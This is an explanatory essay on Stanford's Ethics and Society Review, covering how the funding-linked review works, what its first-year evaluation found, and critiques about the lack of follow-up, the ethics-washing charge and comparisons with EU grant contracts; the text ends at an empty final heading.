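# Critiques and limits of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

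## What is the Ethics and Society Review, and what power does it have?

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a Stanford University process in which a panel of scholars considers how a proposed research project could harm society, and what the researchers plan to do about it, before the project receives its grant. Four Stanford professors set it up in 2020: computer scientist Michael Bernstein, political scientist Margaret Levi, bioethicist David Magnus, and philosopher Debra Satz. They work with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), the university's main AI institute, which awards grants to Stanford faculty and withholds the money until the review is complete.

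The idea for the review came after its founders were turned down for a grant. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* with the four founders, Bernstein recalls that Satz, in an email about the rejected proposal, remarked that existing ethics boards look at risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Bernstein turned the remark into a plan for a review tied to funding, and HAI's leaders agreed to try it. Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020*, the first call for proposals to require the review, described the new body as provisional and called it the Ethics Review Board, a name that was later changed.

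### The gap in research ethics review

American universities already have ethics committees, called Institutional Review Boards (IRBs), which review research for risks to participants. They work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which covers research on human subjects. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator gathers information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A team that trains a model on satellite images has no such subjects, so it has nothing to submit. A team that tests a device on volunteers does need IRB review, but under the same regulation the IRB should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects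 on public policy.

Magnus described such a case to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences. Researchers developing wearable robotic devices had thought carefully about every risk to their study participants, but had not considered the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore the devices in ordinary life, because those problems do not come up in a laboratory.

The gap is less clear-cut than the ESR's own materials suggest. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs identify and try to reduce research-related risks to living individuals, even those who do not meet the definition of a subject, and noted that many IRBs regularly consider such risks. Microsoft Research has run an ethics program since 2013 that also looks at effects on communities and societies. But SACHRP's advice concerns individuals, not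 labor markets or school systems, and Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without any IRB review.

They considered other ways to fill the gap and found each too narrow or too late. Checklists and drop-in consultations are voluntary, so they reach the researchers who already care. Some academic forums, such as the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, have required authors to discuss ethics when they submit a paper, but by then the data, model and evaluation are settled. Grant applications come early, and nearly every researcher has to write them. They call funding "a rare moment of institutional leverage in the university."

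### How a proposal moves through the review

Applicants attach an ESR statement of about one page to their grant proposal. The 2020 version had two parts. In the first, researchers described risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the wider world. In the second, they set out principles that people in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explained how they would apply the principles in their own project. Bernstein and colleagues had found early on that applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, which did nothing to reduce it, and the second part was a response to this problem.

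In a later template, the Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the chairs ask applicants for a description, a principle and a concrete design commitment for each risk. For example, if employers could use a sensing algorithm for surveillance, the researchers might commit to designing it so that all data stays on the user's device. The chairs also ask applicants to leave out anything an IRB will handle, so the statement covers the privacy of people on whom a company might later use the technology, but not the privacy of study volunteers.

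HAI judges the academic merit of the proposals first and forwards only those it would like to fund. The ESR's chairs then assign each one to at least two panelists, one who knows the broad field and one who has a complementary perspective. A medical proposal might go to a physician and a philosopher. In the first year the panelists came from nine departments, and staff members later joined the faculty on the panel. As they developed the process, the founders consulted researchers, HAI and the panelists but not community groups, an omission that Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

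Each panelist reads the proposal with its ESR statement and scores their level of concern from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned"). The chairs use these scores to pick the proposals that most need discussion and to set a cutoff for asking researchers to respond. The researchers never see the scores. Panelists also write comments on the project's risks, whether the researchers have found strategies for reducing them, and whether those strategies appear in the research design. The panel then meets to discuss the hardest cases.

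Every team receives the written comments. Teams whose projects caused little concern also learn that the ESR will recommend funding, and they can choose whether to reply. The rest must respond, which begins what the ESR calls an iteration. The chairs then handle the correspondence, partly because panelists and applicants are colleagues at the same university and the first comments are anonymous. They pass the researchers' answer to the panelists, collect the panelists' views and write a reply, moving to a meeting if email isn't making progress. According to the ESR's website, this exchange takes one to two weeks. The researchers' written answers become addenda to the original statement and can include mitigation commitments, meaning specific steps they promise to take. The ESR then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

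### Who decides

The ESR can hold up a grant and advise HAI against awarding it, but it cannot refuse the money on its own. Bernstein and colleagues write that HAI "wished to retain final decision rights" after hearing the recommendation. Under the instructions to applicants in both the 2020 call and the later template, a case goes to HAI's executive leadership if the researchers and the panel cannot agree on an approach. Applicants must complete the process to receive the money, but HAI could in principle fund a project over the panel's objection. The founders have not reported a case in which it did.

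An IRB has much firmer authority than the ESR. Under the Common Rule, university officials may not approve covered research that the IRB has not approved, and the IRB can suspend or terminate a study that breaks its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm. No regulation gives the ESR this kind of backing. Bernstein and colleagues see some benefit in that. They think the complex rules around IRBs can produce "ethical window dressing," whereas the ESR can change its methods as it learns. But the panel's authority depends on an agreement with the funder, who sets the terms.

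The founders have not always described this authority in the same way. In a Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview, Bernstein calls the review "a gate to funding," while Levi calls it more collaborative than a compliance model. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), Levi goes further and says that decisions are "ultimately up to the individual researcher," who should have good reasons for them and a strategy for any consequences that can be reduced. The student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, updated an article to clarify the panel's role in releasing funds. According to that article, the ESR is not meant to determine whether a proposal should receive money.

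The founders say they want the ESR to coach, and the template describes it as "a coach, not a reviewer." Bernstein and colleagues concede that panelists, as academics, tend to act like reviewers anyway. The ESR also reports to the funder, which pushes it further toward reviewing. HAI's 2026 call for seed grants, its small one-year awards, lists the ESR's recommendations among the criteria for choosing winners.

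### One project in detail

Bernstein and colleagues describe one of the large first-year proposals, in which six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology wanted to build new AI tutoring systems and test them online and in schools. In their ESR statement, the researchers wrote that their tools would multiply what teachers could do, and would teach without a human only where no human was available.

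The panel first asked about teachers' jobs, and what specifically would make the system more useful as an aid to a teacher than as a replacement for one. The researchers cited work that ranks teachers among the people least likely to lose their jobs to AI. They also agreed to design their systems on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room with the student.

The panel also asked whether and how the team would recruit students from varied backgrounds, because a tutor trained mostly on data from students who already do well might serve only them. The team chose a member who specializes in inclusive education for marginalized communities to lead this work, and promised to test whether the system worked for diverse groups.

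The last question was what the system would learn to optimize. If a program is rewarded for keeping students engaged over a long period, the easiest way to increase its reward is to concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those likely to drop out, who are more often poor. The choice of target can produce this result even if nobody intends it. The researchers replied that solving this problem was an explicit goal of their research, and they committed to working with experts in educational equity throughout the project.

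The panel was satisfied and passed the proposal. Its questions were good, especially the last, which turned a general worry about fairness into a fault that an engineer could look for. The answers were more mixed. An outsider could check whether a tutoring system assumes a teacher is in the room, or whether the team ran its transfer tests. It would be much harder to judge whether the researchers had engaged enough with equity experts, and their reply on optimization promised to study the problem but did not yet offer a safeguard. The panel had to accept or reject all of these promises before the work began.

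### The record so far

In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals that HAI wanted to fund, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. All six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) had to go through at least one iteration, and three of those ten went through more than one. The panel cleared the other 25 seed proposals based on their original statements. It eventually supported all 41, "not as risk-free but as having appropriate mitigation plans," as Bernstein and colleagues put it. More than half of the seed-grant researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced their project's design.

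The panel approved all 41 proposals, but this is weak evidence either way about how strict it was. HAI had already screened the proposals, and the authors judged many of them to pose no substantial risk to society. The panel could have approved the rest because it helped every risky project improve, or because it was reluctant to turn colleagues down. At least one panelist was interested in vetoing several projects, and members differed over how readily they should recommend rejection.

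In a November 2024 letter to the US National Science Foundation, scholars from the ESR and Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. That is very roughly thirty proposals a year after the first year, so the review has become routine without growing much. The issues it raises are also fairly steady. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequities in 60%. When no feasible mitigation is enough for the level of risk, the signatories wrote, the ESR tells the researchers why it thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks and then informs the funder, but they gave no count of such cases.

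The requirement still applies to seed grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call requires every proposal, due August 18, 2026, to include a one-page ESR statement as its third page, and says the panel may want more detail. It is less clear whether the requirement still applies to the large awards, called Hoffman-Yee grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* announcement does not mention the ESR, but it refers applicants to a separate page for the full proposal requirements.

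### Where the objections come from

Outside critics have published little about the ESR by name. Much of the sharpest criticism comes from the people who built it and the researchers who went through it, and Bernstein and colleagues published both. One engineer told their interviewers how hard it is to "poke holes in your own story," which is a problem for a review that starts from researchers' own accounts. Nearly all the interviewees said that a more burdensome process would keep them from taking part. Bernstein and colleagues also warned that a review that was too light could become ethics-washing, the appearance of scrutiny without any change in conduct. They asked how a review done before the research starts could become ongoing feedback, and whether it threatens academic freedom. They thought it didn't, because researchers can still look for money elsewhere, but that also raises doubt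 about how much leverage an internal grant can give the ESR. A larger literature criticizes IRBs and corporate ethics programs, but it applies to the ESR only where the ESR resembles them.

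## Does the review change research, or only what researchers say about it?

Applicants to the ESR describe the risks of their own projects, and the founders also relied on applicants' accounts to find out whether the review had any effect. A panelist may notice if an applicant leaves out a risk or plays it down, but nobody has published a comparable check on what grantees later said about the review's influence.

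### What applicants leave out, and what the panel adds

Bernstein and colleagues added the second part of the ESR statement because early applicants played down the risks they named, as people asking for money naturally do. Some applicants still did so after the change. One seed-grant team wanted to build models for interpreting remote-sensing data, such as satellite images, to support sustainability work. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states could already collect the data they needed, so the project would add little to the danger. The researchers also promised to work only on sustainability. The panelists replied that naming malicious use "does not carry teeth," and that the researchers were assuming bad actors would find other datasets more attractive. The panelists then passed the proposal without requiring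 the researchers to defend that assumption, though the researchers may well have been right about the risk.

The panel asked more of the researchers on a project to sense stress at work. They had named oppressive employers and repressive governments as possible users and said they would take privacy seriously, but offered no principle or design feature to address the risk. The panel asked for specific features. After meeting with one of the ESR's chairs, the researchers explained how they would protect data, but still did not discuss what they should do early in the research about the risks of a commercial product. They then promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy-preserving parts of their design and why those parts mattered. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk.

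The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group that includes data scientists from the University of Bristol, talked about the case in September 2021 and concluded that the researchers had not really responded to the concerns. That is a little harsh, since a promise about papers is a response, and Stanford papers can influence how other people build a technology. But the promise was about what the researchers would write about their device, and Bernstein and colleagues report no change to the device itself. The ESR treats this kind of advocacy as a legitimate mitigation. In its later template, it suggests that researchers use their "bully pulpit" to argue for privacy in papers and talks, alongside a commitment to keep the data on users' devices.

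The best reply to the worry about applicants' self-reports is that the panel also finds risks itself. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals from the first year, panelists raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned in their statement. They did so for eight of the ten proposals that went through an iteration and for 18 of the 25 that did not. One of the paper's authors produced these counts by sorting the issues in every statement and panel response into 14 themes. A second author independently coded a subset, and the two agreed almost perfectly.

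Panelists also tended to focus on different issues from researchers. Researchers most often wrote about whether their data, participants or intended users were representative, doing so in 18 statements. Panelists most often added harms to particular groups, such as poorer people who could not use a new technology. They raised such harms in 11 proposals, while researchers had raised them in seven.

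A much larger European dataset shows a similar pattern. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) compared the ethics issues that applicants for European Union research grants declared with those that ethics experts found. Across more than 4,900 proposals, the experts identified over twice as many issues as the applicants, and over three times as many in the physical sciences and engineering. The study included only proposals that the experts had conditionally cleared, which makes the gap look larger than it would across all applications. Most of the issues also concerned areas such as human participants, personal data and safety, which are not the ESR's main focus. Still, the results make it hard to argue that applicants can identify ethics issues on their own.

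The figure of 26 is limited evidence of the review's effect, though. Bernstein and colleagues counted an issue as new if it was missing from the researchers' statement of about one page, so the researchers could have thought of it and left it out. One engineer told the interviewers that the team had already considered most of what the panel asked about. In six proposals, the panelists' additions included matters for an IRB, such as consent or data security. Because 18 of the 26 proposals passed without an iteration, those researchers could read about a new risk without acting on it.

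Panelists were also much better at finding problems than at solving them. They suggested specific mitigation strategies in only six proposals and potential collaborators in two. A medical researcher said the hard part was deciding how important a particular concern was, and that the ESR hadn't helped with that. The panelists' concern scores might have helped, but applicants never see them.

Panelists work from the grant proposal and the ESR statement, both of which the applicants wrote. They can use their own knowledge to think of a possible misuse or a neglected group, but they are less likely to discover a flaw in a dataset that neither document describes.

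The risk counts in a 2024 letter from ESR and Stanford HAI scholars to the National Science Foundation (NSF) don't show whether the review changes research either. Besides the high figures for bias, misuse and inequity, the scholars reported erosion of privacy in 45% of projects, harm from faulty tools or models in 34%, exclusion of affected communities in 26%, and user error in 23%. The ESR team produces such figures by coding each proposal and the panelists' comments. Bias in 80% of HAI projects could mean that most AI projects carry that risk, that panelists are alert to it, or that applicants have learned to mention it from a template that lists common risks. The figure doesn't measure how many biased systems the review prevented. The team also codes the proposed mitigation strategies, which would be more relevant evidence, but the letter contains no figures for those.

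The ESR gives one good example of researchers acting on the review. A team developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realized from the examples in the ESR's template that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The researchers promised to publicize its intended uses and set up oversight, and the panel encouraged them to do more. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR voluntarily. The ESR then began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The researchers did much more than revise what they had written, though this is the ESR's own account of a case it chose.

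Writing the required statement can also prompt researchers to think about risks, even if self-report is a poor way to gather facts about them. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. A social scientist said the requirement led to a conversation with a co-investigator about implications of AI that were new to the social scientist.

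### What grantees said about its influence

The ESR's main evidence about its own effects comes from the 2020–21 evaluation. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23 projects. They did not survey the six teams with large grants, all of which had gone through an iteration. Between December 2020 and February 2021, interviewers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty then spoke to 16 people from 15 of the seed projects. Five of those projects had been through at least one iteration.

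In the survey, 58% of respondents said that the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the program's website, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the estimate is imprecise. The published figures fit 15 positive answers out of 26, but only 23 of the 35 projects answered, which suggests that a few sent more than one response. If the review had no influence on the other 12 projects, the share across all 35 would be a little under 40%.

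Among those who had iterated, 67% reported an influence. This is the expected direction if the panel's questions mattered, but only ten seed projects iterated, and one different answer could move the figure by more than ten percentage points. The survey can't establish that iteration had more influence than writing the statement and reading the comments.

Every respondent was willing to submit to the ESR again, though 37% of those who had not iterated would do so only if required. The rest, including everyone who had iterated, would volunteer. It is to the ESR's credit that the people who had the most trouble with it were the most willing to return. But willingness to repeat a review doesn't show that it changed anything. Researchers had another reason to like it, since 73% of respondents, including everyone who had iterated, agreed that it made public criticism of their project less likely.

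When the interviewers asked what had changed, only four of the 16 people could point to concrete parts of their research that they had altered. Two described significant changes, another had changed how the team engaged with local experts, and the fourth had changed the project's approach to privacy and possible misuse. Six more said it was too early to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect on their design, and one said the panel's advice could have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data.

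The strongest case came from an engineer who told the interviewers that the panel's reaction had made the team rethink its work and that it "might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy," with buildings as one application. Stanford HAI described a similar project led by civil engineer Sarah Billington, whose team wanted to use sensors and machine learning to make buildings respond to their occupants' well-being. The panel worried that an employer could use the system to monitor workers or focus only on their productivity. Billington said the team had not thoroughly considered how future employers in the building might misuse it.

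Billington's team clarified its privacy safeguards and expanded its research to ask how people do and do not want others to use their data. This changed the research itself, because the team had not planned to study that question in the same depth. The other evidence of change is weaker. Privacy was already a major part of the research agenda, and Billington said the ESR "deepened" conversations the team was having. In June 2021, the team was still considering new ways to aggregate and anonymize the data. Billington had also begun to speak about privacy in her talks, at the panel's suggestion.

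Another engineer, by contrast, answered the panel more than once and felt that "the questions weren't going to change our research design in any way" and that the panel just wanted a response on the record.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evaluation. They collected no information about researchers' attitudes or habits before the review, so they had no baseline. Some researchers had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR, which could make them more favorable to it than other academics. The analysis was exploratory, and other influences on the researchers could explain the results. The study also had no comparison group, such as Stanford researchers with similar grants and no ESR. Some participants may have held back complaints because the interviewers, despite promising confidentiality, told them that a report would go to the executive committee of HAI, which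 had just funded them.

The Data Ethics Club made the more basic objection that the paper evaluates how participants felt about the process, but not whether the process achieved its purpose. The objection was right, although the purpose is unusually hard to measure. A technology may harm society years later, when used by a company the researchers have never met, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the review. Changes in research design are much easier to observe, but the evaluation relied on self-report even for those.

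In an interview with the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, Bernstein said he was pleased that a fairly lightweight process could "benefit the design of half of projects." That claim went further than the evidence. Respondents had reported that the process influenced their designs, but nobody independent had assessed whether the designs improved.

### The missing second evaluation

The ESR team says on its website that it is always evaluating whether the review helps, but the site presents results only from the first year. The site lists NSF award 2124734 as one of its sources of support. The NSF's repository links that award to *Ethics and society review*, the December 2021 journal article, which reports the same evaluation and the same 58% and 100% figures. No later evaluation from the award appears to be public.

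The ESR's leaders seem to want better evidence. The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), which administers the review at Stanford, held a discussion with Bernstein, Levi and others about how institutions could reduce the risks of research. According to CASBS's summary, *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers*, participants strongly recommended experiments with rigorous evaluation and cited the ESR's evaluations as an example. The first-year study deserves some of that praise because it reported awkward answers along with flattering ones, but it did not test whether the review caused the changes.

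*Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving IRBs responsibility for harms to groups, partly because there is no strong evidence that compliance with IRBs protects research participants. It recommends coaching of the kind the ESR provides but offers no new evidence that this protects society, and by the paper's own standard the ESR has the same gap in its record as IRBs.

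### Looking at the work itself

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) measures change more directly, though for a different kind of ethics review. It examines papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and the submissions it rejects. The researchers found 2,498 papers on which a reviewer had flagged an ethical concern, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of these, read the likely matches by hand, and identified 446 resubmissions. For each one, they compared the parts of the two versions relevant to the original concern.

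Nishi and colleagues saw no change related to the concern in 217 cases. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms or narrowing a claim. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had changes to the methods or procedures in question, such as removing identifying information, restricting access to data or adding safety evaluations. Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after the paper was rejected.

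Even the 17% may include changes that authors made for other reasons. But the study would miss projects that authors abandoned because of an ethics flag, and those decisions might be the largest effect.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often the ESR succeeds, because its panel sees projects much earlier than conference reviewers do. Nishi and colleagues recommend early review, which supports the founders' decision to attach the ESR to grant applications. But ESR applicants also make their promises while waiting for something they want, so their concessions may not last either.

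The ESR could use the same method. It has the original statements, the panel's comments and the researchers' replies, and someone could compare these with the papers, code and datasets that the projects later produced. The tutoring team's promise to test its system on diverse groups would count as a change in methods if the tests appeared in its later work. The stress-sensing team's promise to discuss privacy in its papers would probably count as a change in wording, even if the team kept it. Comparing these projects with similar Stanford projects that never went through the ESR would help separate the review's influence from changes that researchers would have made anyway. The samples would be small, but the first 41 projects have had about six years to produce work to examine.

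## Does anyone check what happens after the money is released?

In 2021 the founders of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) planned to check on funded projects every year, but there is no public sign that they ever began. This gap matters because the ESR finishes its formal work before the research starts, while its instructions ask applicants about risks that arise after the research is complete, for example when a company sells the technology or a government turns a finding into policy.

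A faculty panel can't reasonably be expected to follow a technology for decades, and according to the instructions, commercial uses may be outside the researchers' direct control. Checking whether researchers did what they promised is much easier. For example, one model commitment in the instructions is to recruit low-income people so that a well-being algorithm's training data includes them. A year later, a reviewer could check whether those people are in the dataset.

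### The annual check

Bernstein and colleagues described the yearly check inconsistently in their 2021 paper. In a table comparing the ESR with IRBs, they wrote that protocols "will be examined annually" as part of the researcher's annual report to the funder. But in the discussion, they wrote that they were still coordinating with HAI to request a brief update, which would show whether the project had changed in ways that called for more conversation or review.

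The modest update they had in mind would have had researchers report on their own projects, and the authors did not mention comparing the original commitments with the finished work. IRBs are stricter about changes. According to the same table, researchers must amend an IRB protocol if their design changes, and the protocol expires after a fixed period, such as three years. In December 2021, Levi told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that the team was also considering ways to help researchers who discover new ethical implications partway through a project.

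Later documents don't show that either plan went ahead. Stanford HAI's 2026 call for seed grants requires a final report thirty days after the project ends. The report should cover findings, impact and future plans, and list any publications, grant applications, articles and talks. In the call, HAI does not ask grantees to report on their mitigation commitments. They could discuss harms under "impact," but HAI says it needs to hear about the "value derived from seed grants" to continue and expand its programs, which gives grantees little encouragement to discuss problems.

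The call refers applicants to the ESR's instructions for details of the process. One version, written after the ESR had worked with more than 70 proposals, covers the panel's feedback and what happens if the panel and applicants disagree, but no later step. Stanford University's page on the ESR describes nothing after the release of funds. HAI may ask for updates privately, or in grant terms that only recipients see, so these sources don't show that nobody ever checks. But the ESR and Stanford HAI scholars didn't mention a follow-up system when they wrote to the NSF in 2024 about how to handle the risks of research, though a working one would have been an obvious example to include.

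They did recommend something like it to the NSF, suggesting that its reviewers ask whether a project plan includes a way to "assess success and evaluate potential harms," and that the agency judge a project's success partly by whether it contributed to any harm. The ESR could follow this advice fairly easily, since its coded records of mitigation strategies would supply most of the promises to ask about.

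A seed grant lasts one year, so an annual report would arrive when the project was over. It could show that the team had broken a promise, but by then it would be too late for the panel to help the team change the design. A short conversation halfway through would be more useful, especially for a team whose plans had changed.

### What a follow-up could find

How much a check could reveal depends on what the researchers promised. When the panel raised concerns about commercial misuse, the stress-sensing team promised to explain its privacy design in every paper. Anyone could check this by reading the papers. But the team could keep its promise while an employer used a similar sensor to watch its staff, because a paper doesn't bind the company that builds the product. One panelist had also pointed the team to earlier work on giving participants information about their own stress levels. Bernstein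 and colleagues do not report whether the team adopted the idea, and a follow-up would have been a natural time to ask.

The remote-sensing team's promise to work only on sustainability did not restrict anyone else who obtained its models. But the team also promised to test the models around the world, particularly in Africa, because similar models tend to focus on America. An outsider could verify those tests from the published results. The panelists suggested that the team gather data on how people in each area were currently surveyed and how the new models might change that, but they did not require a response, so the team could ignore the suggestion.

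The closest thing to a follow-up in the ESR's published cases is the toxicity-prediction project, whose researchers returned voluntarily for guidance. They had promised to monitor how people used their algorithm. Monitoring can only start once the tool exists, and the need for it has no obvious end. The NSF letter does not specify who would do the monitoring after the grant ran out.

The researchers deserve credit for returning to the ESR, but the ESR can't rely on other teams to do the same. Further contact appears to be voluntary once the money is released, and a team that had dropped its safeguards would have little reason to get in touch.

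Nishi and colleagues, who found conference authors dropping concessions after their papers were rejected, propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flag, including its category and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. A similar rule would suit seed grants, because HAI prefers projects whose early results could attract further funding. If grantees had to show the next funder what they had promised the ESR, that funder could ask about those promises while it could still withhold money.

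### Is it ethics-washing?

Bernstein and colleagues warned that a panel with "too light a touch" could turn the ESR into ethics-washing, and they also supplied much of the evidence for that charge. The panel rejected none of the first-year proposals and accepted some weak commitments, including the stress-sensing team's promise about its papers.

In the survey, 73% of respondents thought the review made public criticism less likely. This may be because researchers who fix a flaw give critics less to object to, or because researchers can deflect criticism by saying that an ethics panel approved the project. The survey couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The founders present protection from criticism as a benefit, arguing that companies might want a similar process because it manages "reputational risk" and puts them ahead of future regulation.

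A medical researcher who had been through the review asked who would be held responsible if an approved project did harm. An IRB that passed too many harmful experiments would be "in real trouble," the researcher said, but the ESR did not seem to face such consequences. The researcher argued that a panel that doesn't "take arrows" when something goes wrong has a weaker claim to decide which projects receive money, but did not accuse the ESR of ethics-washing.

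The founders imagined that the ESR might approve an algorithm for deciding which patients need care first, and that someone would later discover racial bias in it. In their scenario, the public would criticize the ESR as well as the researchers, and the ESR "might make a short statement acknowledging the issue" and consider how to do better next time. This answer is thin because they did not propose reopening the review of that project or looking for the same fault in others the ESR had approved. Without any follow-up, the ESR might also learn about the problem from the news.

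There is also good evidence against the charge. At least one team reported changing its central research question after the panel objected, which is more than an appearance of scrutiny. The panel has also dropped questions when given a convincing answer. It asked one earth scientist how the team would share its findings on sea level with nearby Indigenous communities. The scientist explained that living near an ice sheet did not make a community's sea level change more than anyone else's, and the panelists accepted this. The scientist contrasted this with a bureaucratic process that would have demanded "some sort of answer" for the form.

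In 2023, The Stanford Daily reported that the ESR had also received requests to review proposed research outside its formal process with HAI, from people who didn't need the review to get a grant. Some may have wanted protection from criticism, but others presumably found the advice useful.

The founders' aim of coaching researchers also makes the lack of rejections less suspicious, since a good coach would try to get every project to an acceptable standard. Their warning about ethics-washing shows that they understood the danger, but they could still have fallen into it. The charge of ethics-washing seems too strong for the first year as a whole. But for most individual projects, the ESR has no public evidence to answer it, because nobody has reported what the researchers did after they were funded.

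### The case against relying on compliance

Waeiss, Levi, Magnus and a fourth colleague, all of whom have worked on the ESR, explained in February 2025 why they prefer reflection to enforcement. They were replying to Chapman and colleagues, who had proposed large changes to IRBs so that the boards would address harms to groups. They agreed that researchers have a duty to prevent such harms. They also acknowledged that the United States is the only country that prohibits ethics committees from considering the downstream consequences of research, which makes expanding the IRBs' remit look like the natural solution.

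They opposed it because IRBs already have too much work and too few resources. Many members lack adequate training, and the boards are poorly equipped to foresee downstream effects or handle the university-company partnerships common in AI. A new regulator would bring other problems, such as poor communication with existing bodies and uneven application of the rules.

Waeiss and colleagues also objected to using informed consent, in which people learn about a study's risks before deciding whether to take part, to address group harms. Refusing to take part doesn't protect someone from a harm to their whole group. Suppose enough patients share their records for researchers to build a model that insurers later use to deny claims. Insurers could also use it to deny claims from patients who kept their records private.

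They argue that researchers should instead take responsibility themselves, because nobody else is involved at every stage of their work. A focus on IRBs, they add, may encourage researchers to treat ethics as somebody else's job. They suggest that universities consider ethical conduct in tenure and promotion decisions, and that funders provide extra money for costly mitigation strategies.

This is a persuasive case against giving the whole problem to IRBs, but a much weaker case against checking on researchers later. If researchers are the only people present throughout a project, nobody else is likely to notice when they abandon a commitment. A university that wanted to reward ethical conduct at tenure would also need some record of it, and reports on whether researchers had kept their commitments would be a good start.

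A later check doesn't have to be a compliance exercise. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that reviewing a study beforehand is not enough, partly because some researchers treat it as a "tick box" exercise, and that ethics committees should also look back at research. The Embassy of Good Science's *CHANGER Policy Brief*, a summary of recommendations for European ethics committees, promotes a move from one-time, compliance-based reviews to continuous, more supportive ones. Neither work is about the ESR, but both treat continued attention as a way to make ethics review less bureaucratic.

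### Putting promises in the grant contract

Waeiss and colleagues write that the European Research Council (ERC), a European Union research funder, has a process similar to the ESR's. When a project raises complex ethical issues, they write, the researchers' mitigation strategies become part of the grant agreement. This is a surprising example in an argument against relying on compliance, because a funder can enforce a contract.

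Under the EU's previous research program, Horizon 2020, applicants began with a checklist of ethics issues. Buljan and colleagues explain that ERC staff first looked at proposals that raised no immediate concern, and two or more outside experts screened those that needed a closer look. Serious or complex cases could go on to a fuller assessment. Under the current program, Horizon Europe, applicants' ethics self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement and may create obligations that the funder can check later, according to *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for applicants.

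Researchers who can't provide a required document on time must estimate when they will have it. The European Research Council (2023) says it may then make the document a contractual obligation and check it during the grant. Researchers also sign a commitment to fulfill all the ethics requirements. The EU's model grant agreement, which Karatzas (2022) quotes, also requires grantees to comply with any demands that ethics panels add after later checks, reviews or audits, so a panel can respond to a problem that nobody foresaw when the project began.

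The funder can also impose penalties. The European Commission's *Introduction to the Ethics Appraisal Process*, which covers EU research grants in general, describes an internal ethics check, which may involve one or two experts, and a more thorough ethics review by up to five outside experts. As a result, the funder can reject the grantees' ethics documents, add requirements, or suspend payments or the whole project. The Commission uses this monitoring only for projects that raise serious or complex issues, that experts recommend for monitoring, or whose documents a project officer finds unsatisfactory.

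Most ERC grantees face much less supervision. According to the European Research Council's *Ethics guidance*, most grants raise issues that researchers handle in their daily work. Under Horizon Europe, grantees manage these issues themselves, without the contractual deliverables that Horizon 2020 required. Aparisi Rey (2025), in *How to deal with ethics requirements*, places accountability with the lead researcher and the host institution.

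A similar arrangement at Stanford would answer part of the objection. Researchers would have to tell the ESR what they had done if it asked. HAI could limit the requirement to projects that caused the panel real concern. In the first year, only 16 of the 41 teams had to respond to the panel's comments, so the extra work would have been manageable.

But a contract can only enforce what the researchers promised. It would have required the stress-sensing team to write about privacy but would have done nothing about employers. Some applicants might promise less, or use vaguer language, if they knew someone would hold them to it. The panel would then have to insist on specific commitments before recommending funding, which would make it less like a coach.

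The ERC's checks also address different risks from those that concern the ESR. They are meant to ensure that projects meet expected standards and minimize risks to research subjects and researchers. An official can ask for a consent form or a permit, but no standard document shows that a tutoring system will not widen the gap between rich and poor students. Contracts also usually end long before the harms that concern the ESR appear. If a company licensed a stress sensor five years after a one-year seed grant, a clause in that grant would probably help little.

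Stanford would have a further difficulty with enforcement because HAI, the ESR's panelists and the grantees all belong to the same university, whereas the ERC can hold a separate institution to account. Publishing the commitments would help, because outsiders could then compare them with the resulting papers and code. Some researchers may resist, since those who let the ESR share their statements as examples within Stanford asked it not to make them public. HAI could still publish only the final commitments and ask each team to write a few lines on how it had acted on them. That would probably do more to answer the charge of ethics-washing than a penalty clause that Stanford would be reluctant to use against its own faculty.

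## Can small grants give enough leverage, and at what cost to time and academic freedom?

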